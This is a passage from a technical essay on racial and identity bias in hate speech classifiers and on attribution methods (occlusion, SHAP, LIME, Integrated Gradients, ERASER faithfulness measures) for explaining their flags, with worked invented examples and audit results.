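The Davidson classifier wrongly called African American English (AAE) tweets offensive five times as often as other tweets, but it wrongly called them hate speech less often. A platform that removed only posts it labeled hate speech would have harmed AAE speakers much less than one that also removed posts it labeled offensive. Yet the classifier's overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Most AAE tweets in the data were probably labeled offensive, so a classifier could score well on them by calling nearly all of them offensive.

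Sap and colleagues are better known for a smaller figure, that the classifiers were up to twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive. That figure comes from 56 million other, unlabelled tweets, so it covers all AAE tweets, harmless or not. Treating it as evidence of bias assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect. They also scored tweets by survey participants who had stated their own race, so they did not have to guess anyone's dialect. Tweets by African American participants were about 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive as those by white participants.

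Annotators' ignorance of the dialect seems to explain part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, workers answered "yes" in 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English. That fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered "no" only to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment can't establish which answers were right, but it shows that labels depend partly on what annotators know about the author.

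Biased labels also affect the error rates. If annotators wrongly mark a harmless AAE tweet as offensive, flagging it counts as correct. The 46.3% may therefore understate how often the classifier flagged harmless AAE tweets.

### How much of the gap is profanity?

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets: the Davidson and Founta tweets, and earlier collections by Waseem and Hovy, by Waseem alone, and by Golbeck's team. They then applied each classifier to tweets by people whose language the same dialect model linked to Black or white Americans.

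| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

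The main exception was racism. The classifiers trained on the two Waseem collections almost never predicted it, and they didn't predict it more often for Black-aligned tweets.

These are rates of flagging, not false positive rates, because nobody knows which of the tweets were really abusive. Word choice may also explain some of the difference. A form of the N-word that many Black Americans use casually appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the Founta classifier labeled over 90% of those tweets hate speech in both groups. Tweets containing that word therefore account for about 1.9 percentage points of the 5-point gap in the Founta row for hate speech, or nearly two-fifths. The share is about the same for the Davidson classifier's hate label.

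The remaining three-fifths could come from other profanity or from harmless features of the dialect. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same keyword, most of the disparities shrank but did not disappear. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the Founta classifier predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for Black-aligned tweets. Among tweets with the N-word variant, it was very slightly less likely to predict hate speech for the Black-aligned ones.

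Calling this a confound can also be misleading. If AAE speakers use a word affectionately and a classifier flags their posts for it, the flag is just as wrong as one triggered by grammar. Knowing how much of the gap comes from particular words matters mainly for fixing it, since a developer can add harmless examples of one word to the training data far more easily than examples of a whole dialect.

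The dialect model is a more serious problem because it relies on vocabulary. It may sort tweets partly by the same words that the classifiers treat as abusive, which would exaggerate the gap. The comparison by self-reported race avoids this problem, and the disparity there is smaller, so 1.5 is probably a safer ratio to quote for those early classifiers than 2 or 5.

### How to measure over-flagging

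The simplest measure is the false positive rate gap, the difference between two groups' false positive rates. Suppose 100,000 of the million posts in the invented example come from one group, and the classifier flags 4% of that group's harmless posts instead of 2%. As before, 1% of posts are hateful, and the classifier catches 90% of them.

| | The group's posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 |
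| Hateful and flagged | 900 | 8,100 |
| Harmless and flagged | 3,960 | 17,820 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 18.5% | 31.3% |

The group's false positive rate is two percentage points higher than everyone else's. The group writes 10% of the posts but receives 18% of the wrongful flags, yet this raises the overall false positive rate only from 2% to 2.2%.

The gap can also grow when repeated flags lead to a penalty. Suppose a platform suspends anyone after three flags, and a user writes 100 harmless posts. If the errors are independent and no appeal succeeds, the chance of suspension is 32% at a false positive rate of 2%, and 77% at 4%.

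The share of correct flags can't replace the gap in how often the classifier flags harmless posts from the group and from everyone else, because that share also depends on how many of the group's posts are hateful. Even with no gap, it would fall to about 18% if only 0.5% of the group's posts were hateful.

A false positive rate depends on the platform's threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that use the scores directly. They build on AUC, short for area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Here are invented scores for eight posts:

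| | Harmless posts | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mention "gay" | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Don't mention it (the background) | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.70 |

Subgroup AUC uses only the posts that mention "gay". Both hateful posts score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1 and the classifier seems perfect.

BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares hateful background posts with harmless posts that mention "gay". One of the four possible pairs is in the wrong order, because the harmless post scores 0.65 and the hateful one 0.60, so the AUC is 0.75. Any threshold that catches all the hateful posts here also flags that harmless one, so a low BPSN AUC is a warning of over-flagging.

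BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background posts with hateful posts that mention "gay". It is 1 in this example. A low value would suggest that the classifier misses hate against the group.

These measures can still miss a smaller bias. If the harmless posts that mention "gay" scored 0.45 and 0.55 instead, all three AUCs would be 1, but a platform with a threshold of 0.50 would still flag one of them. An audit of a working system therefore also needs the false positive rates at its actual threshold.

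Individual unfairness measures something else, whether the classifier treats the same post differently when only the group changes. It is the average absolute difference in score over *N* counterfactual pairs:

individual unfairness = (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ′)|,

where *f* is the classifier's score and *x*ᵢ′ is post *x*ᵢ with another group's name in it. Suppose "Venezuelans are my neighbours" scores 0.70 and the Norwegian version 0.30, while "I cooked for some Venezuelans" scores 0.20 and its Norwegian version 0.30. The differences are 0.40 and 0.10, so individual unfairness is 0.25. Keeping the signs would give an average of 0.15, which shows which nationality does worse overall but lets opposite errors cancel out.

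The measure needs no labels, which is very useful when annotators disagree. But a classifier that gave every post a score of 0.9 would have an individual unfairness of zero, so a good result means little without the error rates. The measure also works only when the groups are interchangeable in the sentence. Swapping them in a post about slavery or the Holocaust can change what the post means, and a fair classifier's score ought to change with it.

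### What newer tests find

Most of the systems in those early studies are now obsolete. *Lost in Moderation*, a larger audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), covers five commercial services as they stood between March and August 2024: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective. False positive rates ranged from 41% for OpenAI to 77% for Google on HateXplain's posts, and from 3% for Perspective to 58% for Google on Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments. The rates differ too much between datasets for a single figure to describe a service.

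In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 machine-generated sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the service must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues also scored about 35,000 counterfactual pairs, in which they replaced a word for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group. All five services gave higher scores to sentences with LGBTQIA+ terms, and the word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. The researchers found little bias against Latino or Asian people, and the least bias overall in OpenAI's service. The old cause may well persist, since 85% of the HateXplain sentences with one of the neutral words for a marginalised group were labelled as hate.

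The two kinds of test can give different results. Google's service had a very high false positive rate for posts about Muslims, yet swapping the word "Muslim" made little difference. One possible reason is that the service reacts to related words that the swap left in place, such as "Islam". A platform that tested only counterfactual pairs would have missed the high false positive rate.

Two of the researchers read 928 false positives to learn what kinds of post the services wrongly flagged. For most services, neutral sentences with an identity term and factual descriptions of a group made up a large share. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9%, dialect for 1% to 7%, and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. These are shares of the errors in two datasets, so the small share for dialect doesn't mean the services rarely misjudge AAE.

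The readers thought some of the supposed errors were correct flags. Depending on the service, they judged between 11% and 24% of the "harmless" posts to be hateful or couldn't decide why the service had erred. The published false positive rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, whereas biased AAE labels would make them too low.

Sabadin and colleagues tested newer open systems, including guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether requests to a chatbot are safe. They used HateCheck and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten more languages. The table shows the percentage of harmless look-alikes that three of the systems flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate (hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or explicit insults) that they missed.

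| Language | Toxicity classifier (encoder) | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 / 42 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| German | 52 / 40 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Arabic | 44 / 52 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58 / 19 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

Qwen3Guard 8B was clearly better than the encoder in English and German, but it still flagged 26% of the harmless English posts. PolyGuard flagged most of them. A much smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 41% of them, and it flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the counter-speech in the tests. Since the 8B model made fewer of these errors in English than the smaller one, even larger models may improve further.

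These results are limited evidence about LLM moderators. The guard models were built to screen chatbot requests rather than social media posts, and they were tested without a platform's hate speech policy. The researchers have ties to a company that sells moderation software based on behaviour rather than vocabulary, which is the approach they recommend. The multilingual tests leave out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so they don't measure how the systems treat this part of queer speech outside English.

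For AAE, the recent evidence is less direct. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, an open encoder, scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Those ratios could come from scores too low to trigger a flag. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which rate possible answers when developers train a chatbot. The models' accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for AAE text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models tested preferred standard English continuations, even after AAE text.

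None of these three studies measures how often an LLM moderator flags harmless AAE. They make over-flagging plausible, since a model that treats a dialect as incorrect may also treat it as hostile. But a model could favor standard English and still apply a hate speech policy fairly. A platform can find out whether its own system over-flags AAE only by measuring the system's false positive rate for each dialect.

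### Do fewer false flags mean more missed hate?

A classifier with a higher threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more hate, and the groups whose posts are over-flagged are often also targets of that hate. SiftNinja flagged none of HateCheck's neutral mentions, but it missed 91% of the hateful posts.

If only false positives are counted, the users a classifier serves worst can seem the best treated. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard 8B flagged fewer harmless posts in Latin-script Hindi than in any other language, but it also missed 77% of the implicit hate, probably because it processed the language poorly. A simple word list flagged no harmless Hindi posts, because its Hindi entries were in another script, but it also missed all the implicit hate.

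A better classifier can avoid some of this trade-off. When Dixon and colleagues added harmless training examples containing identity terms, both the false positive rates and the false negative rates became more even. The new examples gave the classifier information it had lacked, whereas moving the threshold adds none and can only exchange one error for the other. Anyone who claims to have removed a bias should therefore report how much hate the system now misses, separately for each group.

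### Why dialect is harder to see than a word

Explanations are a promising way to find false flags caused by an identity term, because the term appears in one place in the post. If "gay" causes a false flag, a developer can highlight the word, or delete or replace it and see the score fall.

The features of African American English (AAE) are spread over grammar, spelling and vocabulary. In the additive model with one weight per word, suppose that "gay" adds 1.5 to the score of one harmless post, while ten small features of AAE add 0.15 each to another, for the same total. An explanation that highlights the three strongest words would show the full 1.5 in the first post but at most 0.45 in the second. If the AAE post also contained a mild swear word worth 0.4, that word would top the list, and a reader might conclude that the classifier had reacted only to swearing.

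Some features of the dialect aren't words. AAE speakers can say "she late again" where mainstream English has "she's late again", and an absent verb can't be highlighted. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that syntax was the strongest trigger of the preference for standard English in all six models, so such features may matter more than vocabulary.

Counterfactual pairs are also harder to build for dialect. Changing a nationality takes one substitution, but turning AAE into mainstream English means rewriting the sentence, which can alter its tone. If the score then falls, the cause may be the change in dialect or a more polite tone.

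## How is a reason drawn out of a classifier?

An encoder classifier outputs only a probability, so a developer who wants to know why it flagged a post usually computes an attribution for each word, a measure of how much the word contributed to the score. But contribution can be defined in several ways, so two methods can give the same word very different attributions even when neither contains an error.

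### Deleting one word at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method. The developer deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. In an invented example, a classifier gives "I am a gay man and proud" a toxicity score of 0.80, which falls to 0.25 without "gay". The drop of 0.55 is the attribution for "gay".

Testing all seven words takes eight runs, one for the original post and one for each deletion. Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on a commercial service, but it does need a graded score. If an LLM moderator returns only 1 or 0, most deletions won't change the output, even those that bring the model close to a different verdict.

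Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored words in film reviews by how much removing them hurt a model's classification, and found that some words had negative scores. One review praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and the model rated it as more clearly positive without "bonehead". Developers can use negative scores like this to find words that push a classifier towards the wrong label.

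Occlusion can also miss the cause. If a post contains two slurs and either one is enough for a score of 0.95, deleting either one leaves the score at 0.95, so both get an attribution of zero.

### Sharing the credit between words

The opposite problem arises when words have an effect only in combination. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to versions of "Venezuelans are vermin", again invented:

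| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither "Venezuelans" nor "vermin" | 0.10 |
| Only one of them | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Deleting either word lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, so occlusion attributes 0.70 to each word. The total is 1.40, but the two words together raised the score by only 0.80. The total is too high because 0.60 of the rise occurs only when both words are present, and occlusion counts that 0.60 twice, once for each word.

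The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids the double counting. It is the average of what a word contributes to the score when the words are added in every possible order. If "vermin" comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, a contribution of 0.10. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.70. The average is 0.40, and "Venezuelans" gets the same, so the two values add up to 0.80.

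Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.70 is how far the score would fall if the author left the word out. The 0.40 is the word's share of the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. An author deciding what to edit needs the 0.70, while a developer who wants the words' contributions to add up to the total rise needs the 0.40.

For a post of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

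φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, |*S*| is the number of words in it, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on Shapley values. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only these values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

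The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as posts get longer. A post of seven words has 128 possible combinations of words, and one of 30 words has more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates only a sample of combinations and estimates the values by regression.

SHAP also has to define what it means for a word to be absent, since most models can't handle gaps. In principle, it averages the model's output over whatever might fill the gap, given the remaining words. A common shortcut treats the words as independent, which they are not, so the classifier may score text that nobody would write.

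### Fitting a simple model around one post

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also works by deleting words, but it fits a small additive model to the results. For one post, it works as follows:

1. Delete random selections of words to make several thousand shortened versions of the post.
2. Run the classifier on each version.
3. Give each version a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the original.
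4. Choose the few words that best predict the scores, and fit an additive formula with one number for each.

LIME gives each word in a post a number. A positive number means that the word raised the classifier's score for the post and close variants of it, and a negative number means that the word lowered it. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A hate speech classifier could also rely on words that are unrelated to hate speech but happen to be common in one class of its training data.

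An additive formula can't represent an effect that two words have only in combination. If LIME gives all four versions of "Venezuelans are vermin" equal weight, the best-fitting formula gives each word 0.40, but it predicts 0.75 for the full post instead of 0.90, and −0.05 when both words are missing. If LIME gives no weight to the version without either word because it is too unlike the original, each word gets 0.70. The user's choice of weights can therefore change a word's score from its Shapley value (0.40) to its occlusion score (0.70).

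Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, and derived the weights that Kernel SHAP uses to produce Shapley values. LIME's explanations also vary because it samples at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this uncertainty. Running LIME several times on the same post is an easy precaution.

### Attention weights

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different words. The model computes a relevance score for each word, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the words' representations. Because the model already computes these weights, displaying them takes very little extra computation.

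Attention weights are easy to misread, however. By the time a model applies attention, the representation at the position of "vermin" may already contain information about "Venezuelans", so a large weight there isn't necessarily a weight on the word "vermin" itself. The standard version of BERT also has 144 sets of attention weights, and the user has to decide how to combine them.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention with gradient scores (explained below) in an older kind of network with one attention layer. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same ranking of words, average agreement on classification tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. For a simpler model that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from mixing information between words.

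Researchers have found very different attention weights that give the same result. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". Replacing them with weights that emphasised "was" left the model's score at 0.01.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputed both tests. One of its objections was that Jain and Wallace had computed replacement weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce them. The debate concerned older networks, but it is still a good reason not to present attention weights to users as an explanation without further evidence.

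### Following the slope of the score

Inside a classifier, each word starts as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient for each number is how fast the score would change if that number rose slightly. Input-times-gradient multiplies each number by its gradient. In a purely additive model, where the gradients are the fixed weights, this gives each input's exact contribution.

In other models, the slope can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so both methods give the input no credit, even though nothing else could have raised the output. The same can happen with a post so abusive that small changes no longer affect its score.

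Their solution, Integrated Gradients, measures the slope all the way from a neutral baseline to the actual post:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

Here *F* is the classifier's score, *x* contains the post's embeddings, *x*′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the post. In practice, the developer averages the slope at evenly spaced points and multiplies the average by the distance. In the example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and zero from 1 to 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

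The attributions should add up to the difference between the post's score and the baseline's, so the developer can check the arithmetic by summing them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of that difference.

The baseline is harder to justify for text than for images, where a black picture is a natural choice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended setting all the embeddings to zero. They acknowledged that no real text has all-zero embeddings, but argued that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

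The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients claimed that it was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves new versions with different sets of conditions. Such theorems help people see which properties they are choosing, but they can't establish whether a moderator needs an explanation with those properties.

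### When two methods disagree

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide the change in a model's output among its inputs, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. One input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the starting values to the final ones. The Shapley value gives each input half, because neither can raise the output while the other is still at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result over the other seemed "somewhat subjective".

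Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients on harmful content. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 20,000 news comments from the Civil Comments collection. SHAP concentrated the credit on a few explicit words, such as insults, whereas Integrated Gradients spread it over more of the surrounding text. Two moderators who saw different explanations of the same decision might therefore disagree about whether the classifier had reacted to one word or taken the whole sentence into account.

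Dhara and Sheth suggest that Integrated Gradients captures context better, but credit spread over many words could also be noise. They examined selected comments from one dataset and didn't measure whether either explanation was faithful, so their comparison shows that the choice of method matters, but not which method is right.

### Size and direction

A word's contribution to the score has a size and a direction. Suppose deleting "proud" from "I am a gay man and proud" raises the toxicity score from 0.80 to 0.86. The attribution for "proud" is then −0.06, meaning the word lowered the score. A display that shades words by size alone would highlight "proud" faintly, in the same colour as "gay".

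Gradient methods score every number in a word's embedding, so researchers must combine these scores into one for the word. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this, the mean and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. If a word's embedding had only two numbers, with attributions of +0.30 and −0.30, the mean would be 0, which suggests that the word had no overall effect. The L2 norm would be 0.42, which suggests a strong effect but gives no direction. Attention weights also give no direction, since they are never negative.

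The size of a word's effect may be enough to find posts where a group's name affected the classifier, but telling a user that a word counted against the post also requires the direction of that effect.

A positive attribution doesn't always mean that a word pushed the classifier towards "hateful", because developers often compute attributions for whichever label the model chose. In Dhara and Sheth's study, the model gave one comment a 99.7% probability of being non-toxic, and "war" had the second-highest attribution. If the scores refer to the predicted label, as seems likely, "war" counted towards "non-toxic". A moderator who saw the word highlighted would probably assume the opposite, so a display of highlighted words should state which label they support.

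### What an explanation costs

Wang and colleagues timed several methods on BERT and on Qwen3-4B, a small language model that they prompted to answer whether a comment was toxic.

| Method | What it needs | Seconds per post, BERT | Seconds per post, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Model internals | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| Input-times-gradient | Model internals | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients | Model internals | 0.064 | 1.784 |
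| Kernel SHAP | Scores only | 0.138 | 1.374 |
| Occlusion | Scores only | 0.330 | 4.204 |

Kernel SHAP was faster than occlusion, presumably because it tried only a sample of combinations. More samples would make it slower but more accurate. Integrated Gradients needed about 102 gigabytes of memory for Qwen3-4B, spread over two high-end processors, while occlusion needed about 16.

A large platform could manage this much computation. Explaining the 28,800 flags in the earlier invented example by occlusion would take about 2.6 hours with BERT and 34 hours with Qwen3-4B on a single processor. LIME can take longer. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 versions of each input in their timing example.

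Attribution is more seriously limited for LLM moderators that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues excluded such models because the attributions fell mainly on the intermediate reasoning rather than on the post. Tracing a verdict to the model's own last sentence is of little use to the person who wrote the post.

### Changing the post until the verdict changes

A counterfactual edit is a change to the post that would have changed the decision. It gives the user a sentence, such as "This post would have passed without the word 'vermin'," instead of a set of scores. The EU Court of Justice suggested a similar form of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet credit case.

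Li and colleagues trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changed a classifier's decision. Trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since a post of 20 words has 20 single deletions, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. There can also be several smallest sets. Deleting either "Venezuelans" or "vermin" is enough to bring the post's score below a threshold of 0.80, so a notice that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

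Deleting a group's name is also a poor test of bias. Removing "Venezuelans" from "Venezuelans are vermin" leaves a phrase that attacks nobody in particular, so even a fair classifier's score should fall. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem by swapping in another group's name, since "Norwegians are vermin" is just as hateful.

### Explanations built from the rule

Neither word scores nor counterfactual edits identify the rule that the post broke. An attribution of 0.70 for "vermin" doesn't show whether the problem is an insult, a threat or a dehumanising comparison, or whether the policy protects the target.

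*Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) builds the policy into the classifier's output. It divides each rule into slots that the model fills with words from the post. The rule on dehumanisation has three slots, for the target, the protected characteristic and the dehumanising comparison. "Immigrants are parasites" fills all three and breaks the rule. "Artists are parasites" leaves the protected characteristic empty, since the policy doesn't protect professions, so the post stays up. Another slot records whether the post's author rejects the statement, which lets the system allow "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty".

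The model first fills the slots, and a fixed rule then derives the verdict from them. The filled slots are therefore the real cause of the verdict, and they give a reason for it in the policy's own terms. But a neural network chooses the words that fill the slots, and how it chooses them remains hidden. If a shortcut in the training data leads it to treat "artists" as a protected group, the explanation will be wrong even though it looks orderly.

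Calabrese and colleagues trained the system on part of a collection of 3,535 difficult posts, and it produced a completely correct set of slots for only 14% of the test posts. It sometimes attached an insult to the wrong target, and it once filled a slot with "apes" when the post was about foxes. On the simpler question of whether a post was hateful, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 75%, compared with about 80% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier.

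The ordinary classifier was less dependable than its F1 score suggests. Calabrese and colleagues trained it five times, changing only the random starting point. All five versions had F1 scores between 79% and 81%, but they correctly passed from 21% to 61% of HateCheck's neutral mentions of a group. Training on posts that leave one slot empty may more directly teach a model to tell neutral mentions from hate speech.

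Newer systems can get the same structure by answering separate questions about each post. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) asked models whether a text targeted people because of their identity and whether it was abusive. They counted it as hate only if both answers were yes, though one dataset needed a more complex rule. They compared this method with asking directly whether the text was hate speech. Across three datasets, the separate questions significantly improved the results in 6 of 30 comparisons and made them worse in 11. Neither of the two commercial language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, improved significantly.

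One small model, Decider, found 76% of HateCheck's hateful posts when asked directly but 17% when asked separate questions, where a single wrong "no" clears a hateful post. The same strictness helped a model that had flagged almost every comment in one dataset. The separate questions corrected 1,255 of its false positives. In 96% of those cases, the model judged the comment abusive but not aimed at an identity, so a reviewer can see how it separated offensive from hateful speech.

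Some parts of such an explanation deserve more trust than others. All six decision-model set-ups (systems that choose from a fixed list of answers) scored above 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 at identifying the group mentioned, but none scored above 0.54 at identifying the type of attack, such as a threat or a dehumanising comparison. The two tests used different posts, and some types of attack were rare, so the gap may overstate the difference in difficulty. Still, these systems are much more reliable at detecting that a post is about Muslims than that it dehumanises them, and a user who wants to appeal mainly needs to know the type of attack.

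Structured explanations may be worth giving to moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that they made professional moderators 7.4% faster, while generic explanations made no difference. But Paschalides and colleagues caution against using the answers to individual questions as verified reasons for sanctions. The datasets lack human labels for most of these questions, so a wrong answer can go unnoticed even when the final verdict is correct.

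## How can anyone test whether the stated reason is the real one?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right can't measure its faithfulness. People who already understood how the classifier reached its decision wouldn't need an explanation, and people who don't understand it can only compare the explanation with their own reading of the post, so their answers measure plausibility. Comparing the explanation with words that annotators highlighted has the same flaw. If a classifier flags "I am a gay man and proud" because of the word "gay", careful annotators won't mark "gay" as evidence of abuse, so the true explanation gets a low score.

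Researchers still ask people to judge faithfulness. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five annotators to rate, from 1 to 5, how accurately the words that a model highlighted in 40 HateXplain posts reflected what had influenced its prediction. The annotators saw the post, the predicted label and the highlights, but not how the model scored the post without those words, so they had no way to tell whether the model had used them. For one post, four of the five gave the top mark, although the highlights included "if", "do" and "who".

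An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust decisions explained by punctuation, so they would perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its decisions.

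Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure how faithful an explanation method is for a given model, task or kind of post, because a determined critic can always find some post where a method misleads. For example, a method might be reliable on short insults but poor on long posts that quote someone else.

### Delete the rationale, then delete everything else

Most tests of faithfulness change the post and measure what happens to the score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, proposed two measures that have become standard:

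comprehensiveness = p(full post) − p(post without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full post) − p(rationale only)

If the rationale contains the words that mattered, deleting it should greatly lower the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it chose for the full post. Comprehensiveness measures this drop, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the rationale is kept, which should be small.

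In the earlier invented example, the classifier gives "I am a gay man and proud" a toxicity score of 0.80, which falls to 0.25 without "gay". Suppose that "gay" alone scores 0.78. For the rationale "gay", comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good results, so the explanation is faithful as far as these measures can show. The reason is still invalid, because no sensible rule forbids the word "gay". An auditor wants to know when a classifier really did flag a post for a reason the rules don't allow, as it did here.

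The two measures can also give conflicting results, as two other invented posts from the discussion of attribution show.

| Post | Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man and proud" | "gay" | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| A post with two slurs, either of which is enough for a score of 0.95 | One of the slurs | 0 | 0 |
| "Venezuelans are vermin" | "vermin" | 0.70 | 0.70 |

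If a post contains two slurs, either of which is enough to produce the full score, an explanation that cites only one has perfect sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness is as bad as an irrelevant word's, because deleting the cited slur doesn't change the score. With "Venezuelans are vermin", an explanation that cites only "vermin" has good comprehensiveness, because deleting the word lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, but bad sufficiency, because the word alone also scores only 0.20. The slur explanation leaves out a second cause, which only comprehensiveness detects, and the "vermin" explanation leaves out half of a joint cause, which only sufficiency detects. A study that reports just one measure can therefore make an incomplete explanation look complete.

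Attribution methods score every word instead of choosing a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted or kept only the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. Some of their documents ran to thousands of words, but in a seven-word post, 10% is less than one word, so the result depends partly on rounding. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applied the same measures to large language models, testing LIME and Kernel SHAP with cut-offs from 10% to 50%. It scored the words in the instructions as well as in the text. For an LLM moderator, that would mean measuring the influence of both the policy's wording and the post's.

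### Is the word needed, and is it enough?

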